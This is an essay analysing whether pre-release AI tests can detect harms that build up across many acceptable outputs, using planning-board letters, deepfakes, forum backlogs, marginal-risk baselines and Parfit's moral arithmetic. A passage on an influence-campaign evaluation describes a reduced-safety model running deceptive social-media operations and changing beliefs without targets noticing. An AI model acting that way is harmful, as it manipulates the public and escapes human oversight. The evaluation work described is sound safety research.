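# Can tests before release account for AI harms that no single output causes?

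## What tests before release examine and what they leave out

A pre-deployment evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any test or assessment whose result is available before the system is released to the public. Most such tests examine outputs. An output is one response, image, video or action that a system produces. A tester sends a request and judges whether the output is acceptable. This method suits harms contained in a single output, such as working instructions for a weapon. It is much less suited to harms that build up from many outputs that are each acceptable.

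Suppose a county planning board invites comments on a wind farm, and 40,000 residents ask the same chatbot to help them write a letter. Each letter is accurate, civil and legal, and expresses a view the resident holds, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would pass them all. But the letters have the same structure, the same few arguments and many of the same phrases. The board's staff can no longer tell residents' opinions from a bulk mailing, so they give all letters less weight, including those that people wrote unaided. A board member who dislikes an engineer's genuine and damaging letter dismisses it as machine-made. The local paper quotes from the letters and prints much the same paragraph five times.

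This story involves three harms. The staff have lost trust in letters as evidence, including true ones. The board member has gained a liar's dividend, which is the benefit of falsely dismissing a true report or recording as fake. And the supply of information has become polluted, because uniform machine-made text now fills a source people relied on. Unreliable text would pollute it too.

All three harms are cumulative, meaning they arise from many outputs or uses together, though each alone may be harmless or nearly so. They are also non-attributable, at least in part. Nobody can identify the letter that did the damage, and if the residents had used five chatbots from five companies, nobody could identify the company either. The liar's dividend is the hardest of the three to attribute. The engineer wrote the letter by hand and the board member needed no AI system to deny it, so that particular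 lie involves no output that anyone could have tested.

Showing that the chatbot caused any of this requires a comparison. A baseline is the starting point for measuring a change, such as the weight the board gave to letters last year. The counterfactual is what would have happened this year without the chatbot. The two can differ a good deal, since campaigns sent form letters long before chatbots existed and the board may have been losing patience anyway. Before release, a tester can measure the baseline but can only predict the system's effect on the board.

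### How a release test works

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a directed test in which evaluators choose a target, such as a risk of harm, turn it into something they can observe, measure it, and judge the result against a standard such as "safe enough". For a chatbot, this usually means running a set of prompts, scoring the responses by a rule, and comparing the failure rate with a threshold to reach a decision.

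Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, except that Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted customers. One test uses requests that break the company's usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A response passes if it does not help with the requested harm. The pass rate was 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation) and 99.53% with the consumer product's system prompt. A matching set of legitimate requests checks whether the model refuses requests it should answer. Without a system prompt, it refused none of them.

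The use of thresholds in release decisions is most visible for the gravest risks. Anthropic distinguishes a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon from one that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Fable 5.1 had reached only the lower level, and released it with its predecessor's biological safeguards. Getting from scores to a verdict takes judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He adds that readers cannot tell how high a score would have crossed the biological threshold, though he thinks the method mostly leads to good decisions.

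The arithmetic in the middle is simple. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if response *i* fails and 0 if it passes. Over *n* prompts,

failure rate = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

Each term depends on one prompt and the response to it. The total is therefore the same whether the passing responses are all different or identical word for word, and whether ten people or ten million would go on to receive them. The 40,000 letters have a failure rate of zero. (Small effects can also escape a test for statistical reasons, even when the scoring rule is aimed at them.)

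Multiplying published failure rates by the number of users does not give a reliable count of bad outputs. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety benchmarks consist of conversations modelled on difficult real cases, chosen because the company's existing models were not yet handling them well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such benchmarks are good for telling whether a new model is better than the last one, but close to useless for estimating how many bad outputs users will encounter.

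Developers now test some whole conversations as well as single answers. For Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, policy experts write a persona, goals and tactics for a simulated user, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. OpenAI runs test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. These tests catch problems that tests of single answers would miss. But they still cover only harm within one person's dealings with the system, whereas the harm in the example arose across the residents' 40,000 separate conversations, each of which was fine on its own.

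### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

The best-known attempt to describe what such testing omits is the three-layer framework of Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who took the idea from safety engineering. An older approach in that field examined each component for ways it could fail and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. That was workable for hazardous materials in constrained industrial processes, but it fails where people and software interact freely, because whether harm occurs then depends on the interaction as well as on the parts.

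The framework separates evaluations by what they examine, and the authors use misinformation to illustrate it:

- **Capability** evaluations examine the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters. For misinformation, the evaluator measures how often the system produces false statements.
- **Human interaction** evaluations examine the people who use the system or meet its outputs. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it, in what setting, and whether the product labels it as synthetic. Evaluators can run controlled experiments or watch people use the system in a real workplace, and some effects call for long studies because they appear only after repeated exposure.
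- **Systemic impact** evaluations examine society, the economy and the natural environment. Whether misinformation damages public knowledge or trust in shared media depends on things outside the system altogether, such as habits of sharing and the presence of institutions that check facts.

Cumulative harm falls mostly under systemic impact, where Weidinger and colleagues place two relevant kinds of effect. The first is that knowledge and creative work become more alike, which may emerge only when very many people use a system. The second is effects that are too small to detect in individual interactions but become noticeable across a society.

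According to the paper, evaluators can work on all the layers at once rather than in stages. That is true, but the paper also acknowledges that a system's direct impact on society may stay unknown until after deployment, and that evaluators must rely until then on forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants the answer before release. A capability test can use the same system the company is about to release, but a test of systemic impact has to use a substitute for the society that will receive it. For example, evaluators could give a mock planning board a few hundred machine-written letters and see how its members treat the genuine ones. The result would be informative only to the extent that the mock board resembles real boards that have dealt with such letters for two years.

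Two reviews from the same group found that most safety evaluations of generative AI deal with capability. The usual figures come from *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), which reported that 85.6% of the evaluations the team had found dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact. That mapping stopped in October 2023. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 200 evaluations up to mid-December 2023 and found the same imbalance. It also found four evaluations of audio output and none of video, a notable gap given concerns about fake footage.

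These figures are three years old and predate the current generation of models and tests. The selection criteria also skew them, because Rauh and colleagues counted only evaluations that had been published in English and applied to a generative AI system. The count therefore left out survey research on trust in news that involved no such system, as well as companies' private tests. Counting also gives a year-long field study the same weight as a list of prompts. So the 5.3% figure is decent evidence of where researchers had put their effort by 2023, but poor evidence of what they could measure. Rauh and colleagues argue that closing the gap doesn't require inventing methods from scratch, since other disciplines have long had ways to study people and institutions.

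Their explanation of the imbalance is mundane and seems largely right. AI practitioners know and like automated benchmarks. Developers publish capability results when they announce a model. Outsiders can query a commercial model but usually cannot inspect its training data or filters.

The way evaluation work is divided reinforces this pattern. Weidinger and Isaac call safety evaluation a shared responsibility, but assign the main responsibility for capability to model developers, for human interaction to application developers and designated public authorities, and for forecasting effects on society to wider public stakeholders. This division sensibly follows expertise. However, the developer usually decides when to release a model, and universities or statistical agencies may not have access to it by then. The people best able to study cumulative harm are therefore poorly positioned to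 influence the release decision, which pre-deployment evaluation is meant to inform.

### What developers' frameworks and late-2026 tests cover

Large developers now write down in advance which risks they test for and how they will respond to the results. Anthropic has two such documents. The first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued under that policy in August, covers misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings and describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out how the company meets its obligations under a California law and a European code of practice, and includes a category for harmful manipulation.

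OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Because of that finding, OpenAI tightened controls even on use inside the company. As with Anthropic's weapons thresholds, a dangerous ability in an identified system triggers safeguards. This approach is hard to apply to the letters, because writing a decent letter is not a dangerous ability.

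The tests that come closest to examining society-wide effects are in the system cards. The table gives results that Anthropic published on September 1, 2026, for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt. The exception is the influence campaign test, which Anthropic ran on a "helpful-only" variant, with reduced safety training, to see the model's raw ability.

| Test | Unit that receives a score | Size | Result |
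| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election integrity, single requests | One response | 300 prohibited and 300 legitimate prompts | 99.67% of responses to prohibited prompts harmless; no refusals of legitimate ones |
| Election integrity, longer exchanges | One conversation | Simulated users | 90% of conversations appropriate throughout |
| Political even-handedness | A pair of responses | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | 98.3% even-handed |
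| Influence campaign | One simulated campaign | Two scenarios, eight runs at each of three difficulty levels | Median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at the highest difficulty (higher means more capable) |

Of the tests run before release, the even-handedness test is the most useful for harms that no single output causes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced it to measure whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality. The tester sends two prompts from opposite ideological sides, and a Claude model grades whether the two responses are comparable. A slight political lean that would have little effect in one conversation could have a large effect across a hundred million. Because the test averages over 1,350 pairs of prompts, it can detect this one ingredient of a cumulative harm before release. Fortune (2025) reported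 Anthropic's results for models of that time, which ranged from 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Meta's Llama 4, with xAI's Grok 4 at 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%.

The score does not measure how the responses affect readers' opinions or how similar they are from one user to the next. A model could earn 100% by giving everyone who asks about a tax proposal the same two balanced paragraphs, and a public that had all read them might argue about taxes in a narrower way than before. There is also a question about the grader, since Rauh and colleagues warn that shared biases and blind spots can grow when systems built on the same base model evaluate each other.

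In its election test, Anthropic checks responses to the 300 prohibited prompts for harm, but for the 300 legitimate prompts it reports only how often the model refused. A model that never refused a legitimate prompt would get the ideal score of zero, whatever the answers contained. This is reasonable if the concern is an overcautious product. But ordinary voters send legitimate requests in great numbers, and if chatbots change how people in a country learn about elections, most of the change will presumably come through those requests.

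The influence-campaign test covers a whole campaign rather than single outputs. The model gets tools to create accounts, post and track results on several simulated social media platforms. It then runs a campaign for several simulated weeks while the environment bans accounts and limits posting. In one scenario it tries to reduce turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between groups. Anthropic compares the scores with two tiers of capability. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing.

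The helpful-only variant scored in the range that the company associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, scores were near the maximum, so the test no longer distinguished between models close to the threshold. Second, the targets were users simulated by Claude, whereas Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that its helpful-only variant was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1's and more capable than the earlier Opus 5's.

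The admission about simulated users matters beyond this test. The harm here has a culprit, a goal and a fixed set of targets, which should make it much easier to study than a slow loss of trust, yet the developer still could not say before release how the model would affect real people. The remedy, refusal, also applies only to deliberate misuse. Anthropic reports that the fully trained model refused to run either campaign, but the case of the letters involves no request that the chatbot should have refused.

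The table of contents of the Mythos 5.1 system card has well over a hundred entries, on subjects from weapons to the model's own welfare. No heading refers to public trust, the quality of information in society at large, or how similar the model's responses to different users are. The card is where Anthropic sets out its pre-deployment evaluations, but it has no section devoted to effects on people who never use the model. Other sections may contain some relevant material, and Anthropic could also study its effects on society outside the card.

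Anthropic describes many results as comparable to Mythos 5 or somewhat better or worse, and OpenAI measures Astra mainly against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both baselines are earlier models that people were already using. Such comparisons give a rough idea of marginal risk, the risk that a new system adds to what existing systems and tools already make possible, but not of how a society with chatbots differs from one without them. A company could release ten models in a row, each no worse than the one before, while its users grew from a million to a billion, and these comparisons would not reflect that growth.

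## How harm adds up when no output is harmful

Harm can build up from acceptable outputs in at least four ways. Many tiny effects can add up to a large one. Many contributions can together push an institution past a limit. A kind of evidence that everyone relies on, such as video, can lose its value. And several developers can together contribute more than enough to cause a harm, so that it would still happen if any one of them stopped. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Real cases mix these, as the planning board's letters did, but it helps to separate them because a release test misses each for a different reason.

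### A sum of tiny effects

Harm of this kind is usually compared to pollution. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes a refinery whose releases of waste each have little impact but together have a significant one. It also reports the law scholar Nathalie Smuha's view that opaque AI systems resemble pollution in that it is hard to prove they caused a harm that took years to build.

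Suppose a chatbot leans slightly towards one side of a ballot measure. Each time someone reads its answer, the chance that they support the measure rises by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. Fifty million people each read 20 such answers. If the effects add, each person's chance of support rises by 0.2 points, and

50,000,000 × 20 × 0.0001 = 100,000

people end up supporting a measure they would otherwise have opposed. I.e. a billion exposures change one mind in every 10,000. These numbers are invented, but 100,000 votes would decide a close election.

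Could an experiment detect this? The usual design assigns people at random to read the chatbot's answers or not, then compares the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the effect measured in standard deviations. (The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², from the cut-offs for 5% and 80%.) When half of people support the measure, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. One exposure therefore has a *d* of 0.01/50 = 0.0002, and detecting it takes about 392 million people per group, which is more than the population of the United States.

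All 20 exposures together have a *d* of 0.004, which lowers the required sample to about 981,000 people per group. That is 400 times smaller than the sample needed for a single exposure, because the effect is 20 times larger and the required size falls with the square of the effect. A big platform could run that experiment, but showing nearly a million people 20 answers each is hard to distinguish from releasing the system. A more ordinary study before release, with 1,000 people per group, can reliably detect only effects of about six points or more, some 30 times the combined effect of all 20 answers.

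The total of 100,000 people assumes that the effects of separate answers add. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, sets out the range of possibilities. At one extreme, every act has the same effect however many other people act, so the marginal effect (what one more act adds) equals the average. At the other, extra acts beyond some number add nothing. In between, each act adds less than the one before. If every answer had half the effect of the previous one, 20 answers would move a reader by 0.02 points instead of 0.2, and the total would fall to 10,000 people. An experiment with a single exposure could not distinguish these possibilities, even if it recruited its 392 million people per group. Epidemiologists call this the dose-response relationship and disagree about its shape at low doses.

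### A threshold crossed by many contributions

In a law review article on large-scale risks from AI, Kolt describes an early case from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions. The forum banned all answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and people could produce far too many for it to vet one by one. This is an imperfect example of harm that no single output causes, since many of the answers were individually bad. But people had always posted some bad answers, and the forum could not cope with the new quantity.

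In a simplified example, a forum's volunteers can check 1,000 answers a day. People write 700, and each chatbot in use adds 100 more of about the same quality. With three chatbots, the volunteers just keep up. With a fourth, 1,100 answers arrive each day, and after a month 3,000 are unchecked. Readers can no longer assume that someone has checked what they are reading, even though the answers are no worse than before.

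A test of any one of these chatbots on its own would correctly find 800 answers a day and no backlog. A more sensitive experiment would not help, because an extra contribution below the limit has no effect on the backlog. It would be more useful to measure the forum's spare capacity, which is a property of the forum rather than of any chatbot. Someone could measure this before a release, provided they knew which institutions to look at and what other developers were about to do.

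### A shared signal that loses value

Video works as evidence because footage of an event is much more likely to exist if the event happened. The philosopher Don Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, bases an account of deepfakes (realistic videos made with machine learning) on this fact. Let *S* be an event and *R* a video that shows it. The video carries the information that the event happened if

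P(*R* | *S*) > P(*R* | not *S*),

meaning that such a video is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. The larger the first probability is relative to the second, the more information the video carries. Deepfakes raise the second probability, so they reduce the information that videos carry to viewers, and this includes genuine videos. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the idea with Fallis's own analogy of the king snake, which is not venomous but in some species looks much like the venomous coral snake. Where king snakes are common, the pattern is a less reliable sign of venom, though the coral snakes have not changed.

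Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows the size of the loss. Suppose a viewer thinks it equally likely that a politician did or did not take a certain bribe. Suppose also that someone films half of all real bribes, and that a convincing fake exists for 1% of the bribes that never happened. Since the prior odds are even, the probability that the bribe is real, given a video of it, is

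0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01) = 98%.

If fakes exist for 25% of the bribes that never happened, the probability that the bribe happened is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 67%. The table also includes results for a viewer who initially thought the bribe unlikely.

| Share of false events with a convincing fake | P(*R* \| *S*) / P(*R* \| not *S*) | Belief after the video, starting from 50% | Belief after the video, starting from 10% |
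| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 | 98% | 85% |
| 7% | 7.1 | 88% | 44% |
| 25% | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

The last column matters most for journalism and the courts, where footage is often most valuable when it shows something unexpected. A clip that once made an unlikely bribe 85% probable now leaves it at 18%. The table also shows the liar's dividend. When the politician says the clip is fake, a viewer with even prior odds should give that denial a 2% chance of being true in the first row and a 33% chance in the third, even if nobody has faked anything about this politician. Experiments on trust would be needed to show whether real viewers reason this way.

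Some philosophers accept the information loss but deny that it matters much. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, point out that animal signals survive much mimicry. Faking often takes a lot of resources, other animals may punish cheats, and sender and receiver often both benefit from honesty. The two philosophers find similar protections around photography, such as penalties for photojournalists who doctor pictures. They also argue that trusting video could still be sensible even if most of it were fake, as long as most fakes were harmless, like invented clips of funny cats.

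One of their protections has weakened. In 2022 they wrote that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, considerable editing skill and a lot of source footage, whereas a child could film something real with a phone. They conceded that the signal might fail if faking became as easy as filming. By September 2026, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that appearance no longer reveals whether a scene was filmed or synthesized. Penalties and common interests remain, and Jia and colleagues think trust can rest on other evidence, such as records of how a file was made and altered. If so, the 25% in the calculation would vary with the source of the video. It would be low for a broadcaster with a reputation to lose and high for an anonymous account. Honest people who film on a phone and are unknown to their viewers would presumably lose the most.

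There is also disagreement about how fakes weaken footage as evidence, which affects what a test could measure. One view is that the damage depends on the number of fakes in circulation. Another is that the ability to make them is enough, just as an easily forged banknote proves little even if nobody has forged one yet. Harris objects to both. The first leaves out how easily a viewer could have been fooled. The second implies that photographs stopped being good evidence as soon as people could edit them convincingly, and it can't explain why footage of a politician using a slur is more suspect than footage of the same politician uttering a platitude. Harris argues that the damage depends on the probability of fakes in a given setting. If so, a capability test before release can measure how easily the system makes a convincing fake, but the probability also depends on who wants such a fake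 and what other tools they already have.

### Overdetermination

In the forum example with four chatbots, removing any one would let the volunteers keep up again, so each developer could have prevented the whole problem by staying out. If a fifth chatbot joins, removing any one of the five still leaves 1,100 answers coming in each day. The backlog would grow more slowly, but the forum still could not promise that someone had checked every answer. The problem is worse than it was with four chatbots, yet every developer can now truthfully say that withdrawing would not have solved it.

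This seems to describe fake video today fairly well. If one company withdrew its video generator, people who wanted a fake would mostly use another. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat this as typical of what they call systemic risks. These risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly, and responsibility for them is spread across many actors.

The usual test for whether something caused a harm is to ask what would have happened without it. Under this test, each developer in the forum is responsible for all of the harm when there are four of them, which adds up to 400%, and for none of it when there are five. One way to fix this is to consider the order in which the developers arrived. If every order was equally likely, each of the five had a one-in-five chance of being the fourth to arrive, which tipped the forum over its limit. Each is then responsible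 for a fifth of the harm, and the shares add up to 100%. A developer who doesn't know before release how close the forum is to its limit is in much the same position, and should count some chance of being the one that crosses it.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Developers mostly handle these questions by estimating a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, rather than the absolute (total) risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider this approach generally sensible. Marginal risk isolates what a release changes, which is the part the company controls. It is also easier to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and their absolute probabilities are very uncertain.

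*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate marginal risk. Analysts write out a scenario, such as a cyberattack, and estimate each of its parameters as if nobody used language models, relying on historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then repeat the estimate with the models included and take the difference. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, so developers can concentrate the most intensive testing on releases that exceed the best closed models. The framework acknowledges that this comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow.

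*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. It also says that the right baseline for many AI risks is unclear. The baseline could be the world without current AI systems, the world with them, or the world with only competitors' systems.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, think the choice of baseline matters a great deal. A pre-AI baseline assumes, for example, only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent in saying which they used, and warned that with post-AI baselines each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues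 (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue more broadly that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

The video example shows how releases that each look safe can add up to a large loss. Suppose fakes exist for 1% of false events, and each new release raises that figure by one point. A regulator compares each release with the situation just before it, and blocks any that would lower a viewer's justified belief in a video by more than two points. The first release lowers belief from 98.0% to 96.2% and passes. After 24 releases belief has fallen to 67%, though every release passed. Each release also looks safer under this rule as the situation worsens, because there is less trust left to lose. The 24th lowers belief by only 0.9 points, half as much as the first.

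A rule that limits the percentage growth in risk does even worse. If every release may be 10% riskier than the last, risk doubles after about eight releases and is nearly seven times the original after 20. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth, especially for open-weight models, because nobody can effectively withdraw them once they are published.

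Some companies go further and use a competitor's model as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks at that time allowed them to relax safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can verify a competitor's safeguards well enough to know whether that is true. They add that some harms, including those to users' mental health, probably grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, so a second company with weak safeguards would add to the harm. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it should be allowed to be less safe because a competitor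 has killed more passengers.

European transport regulation has a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This works for trains partly because a new train usually replaces an old one. But a new chatbot usually joins those already in use, so it can be as safe as any of them and still add to the total harm.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to asking only how much risk one more developer adds when others are already taking the same gamble. It draws a comparison with a careless virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The discussion of the post includes an example that can be taken further. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With one developer gone it is still 96%, so each can claim a marginal risk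 of just 3.2 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to 9.6 points, which leaves almost 90 points of the total risk unassigned to any developer.

A fixed pre-AI baseline avoids this drift but has other faults. In the video example, a rule that belief may never fall more than ten points below its original level would block the sixth release, whose developer could fairly complain of being punished for the first five. Evaluators also need to know the original level. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, says that purely technical tests cannot measure or correctly attribute an increase in harm over pre-AI levels, and calls for measuring a baseline before deployment, perhaps with the World Values Survey. But Kolt notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. For chatbots in general, anyone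 who had not measured trust by early 2023 has to reconstruct it from whatever surveys were done at the time.

### The harmless torturers

Parfit asked whether anyone does wrong when no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. His best-known case is in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Sanchez (2014) quotes in a blog post on harassment and racism. A thousand torturers used to torture one victim each. Now each presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped doing wrong. Shrader-Frechette (1987) raises the same question in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* about the many people who suffered allegedly imperceptible harm from the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at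 Bhopal.

In 1984 Parfit believed that some cases of this kind could be explained only by what people do together. On that view, a torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that inflicts great suffering, however little his own button press adds. Parfit withdrew this in the 1988 draft and argued that the effects of each act are enough to explain these cases. In his example, a torturer's visiting nephew finds the machines already half primed and presses a button for fun. Parfit argues that it can't matter morally whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed the machines, because the nephew adds the same amount to the victims' pain either way. Group membership therefore doesn't explain why his act is wrong.

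The draft also suggests imagining that effects too thinly spread to arouse sympathy are all concentrated on one person. Parfit holds that if the totals and their distribution are the same, the two acts are equally wrong, although someone who can inflict concentrated harm may have a worse character and deserve more blame. By this reasoning, in the ballot measure example, a chatbot that changes 100,000 minds among 50 million readers has as large an effect as a campaign that picks out 100,000 people and misleads all of them. But Parfit's method also counts good effects, and 50 million people presumably got some use out of the answers, so the comparison does not show that the developer should withhold the chatbot.

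Overdetermined harms are harder for this view, since the single act may make no difference. Parfit's example is two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. Neither made the victim worse off than the other's shot would have. If neither knew about the other, both still acted wrongly, because each had every reason to think he was killing someone. The case is more troubling when each person knows the harm will happen anyway, as in much pollution. Parfit's answer then depends on whether holding back requires a sacrifice. If it doesn't, each should hold back so long as there is the slightest chance that enough others will too, since that cannot make things worse and might make them better. If it does, and the others are sure to carry on, the sacrifice may be pointless.

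This is close to the reasoning in the companies' frameworks. Safeguards are expensive, and a company that expects its competitors to be careless can argue that its own caution makes no difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the danger that each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Parfit's argument excuses a company only if the others would act the same way whatever it did, which seems doubtful when there are only a handful of large developers and they read one another's policies.

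### Whether a tiny effect is really zero

A sceptic can reply that an effect of 0.01 points may be no effect at all, in which case multiplying it by 50 million still gives zero.

One form of this objection is that if a victim cannot feel any difference, perhaps the pain is no worse. Parfit believed pain could get worse imperceptibly, but he admitted this was open to doubt and did not pursue it in the draft. The ballot example doesn't depend on whether he was right. An average shift of one in 10,000 could mean that everyone's opinion moves by an amount too small to notice, but it could equally mean that one reader in 10,000 changes sides completely and the others do not change at all.

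Another form is harder to dismiss, because some contributions plainly add nothing. In Parfit's example, many people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to wounded men in a desert. While the cart has room, every pint gives each man a little more to drink. Once it is full, an extra pint only makes a pint overflow. Similarly, the chatbot's argument may add nothing for a reader who has already heard it from four other chatbots.

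One argument against the sceptic is that the torturers' victims are in agony, and a thousand button presses with no effect could not add up to agony, so at least some of the presses must have made a difference. This is sound, but it relies on a total that everyone can see. Nobody knows the total for a new chatbot, and the tester is trying to work it out from the effect of a single output. The figure of 100,000 changed minds is calculated from an assumed effect of 0.01, so it is not evidence for that assumption.

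Multiplying can produce an alarming figure from uncertainty alone. Suppose an experiment with 1,000 people per group finds no difference after one exposure, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. Across 50 million people, the upper end of that range implies that the chatbot could change 2.2 million minds, and the lower end implies that it could change as many in the opposite direction. The sceptic is right to ignore both numbers. But the experiment doesn't favour an effect of zero over one of 0.01, because its result would have been much the same in either case.

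The objection is weakest against the shared signal. If viewers can't tell fakes from genuine footage, each video carries less information as fakes of the relevant kind increase. This follows from the definition and doesn't require an experiment on persuasion. Researchers still have to measure how many such fakes there are.

A persuasion study's finding of "no effect" means little unless the study also reports the smallest effect it could have detected, which was about six points with 1,000 people per group. The developer usually chooses the study's size. As Kolt points out, diffuse harm falls on society rather than on the organisations that build AI systems, so they have little reason to pay for a larger study.

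## Testing many outputs together, long conversations and simulated populations

A test that scores responses one at a time passes all of the planning board's letters. Before release, a developer can instead score many answers to the same question together, follow one simulated user through months of conversations, or put a hundred simulated people on a mock social network. These tests need only the unreleased model, some other models and computing time.

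### Scoring a set of answers

A set-level test scores a property of many outputs together, such as their diversity. The tester picks a question with no single right answer, asks it many times, and turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have almost nothing in common. For *n* answers with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ,

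mean similarity = (sum of cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) over all pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

A test can score a set of answers by adding up a score for each pair. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. Because each score depends on two answers, the set can get a bad total even if every answer passes on its own.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran this test on more than 70 language models. They took 100 open-ended questions from a collection of about 26,000 that people had asked a chatbot, and generated 50 answers to each question from each model, using high-randomness settings. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity of the 50 answers was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

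Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, although they come from rival companies in different countries, and their descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared whole phrases. Two versions of the Qwen model gave the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. If this is typical, any of several models would have produced the same lack of variety, so the board's letters would not have been much more varied if residents had switched to another chatbot or if one developer had withdrawn its model.

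Concern about uniform text predates this study. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites a story-writing experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024. Help from generative AI made individual stories more creative but also made the stories more similar to one another. Each writer had good reason to accept the help, and a reviewer who scored the stories one at a time would have found only the improvement. Although it requires human writers, the experiment comes closer to measuring effects on society than the test by Jiang and colleagues, because it measured what people wrote with a model's help instead of what models write alone.

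### What counts as too similar

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to different questions share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any person or model that stays on topic will score far above them. Jiang and colleagues now describe those random pairs as only a guide to the scale. A harder comparison uses pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in the original data by having Claude Fable 5 name the main idea of each answer and, separately, by using an algorithm to group the embeddings.

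| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different ideas, according to Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the grouping algorithm | 61% | 32% |
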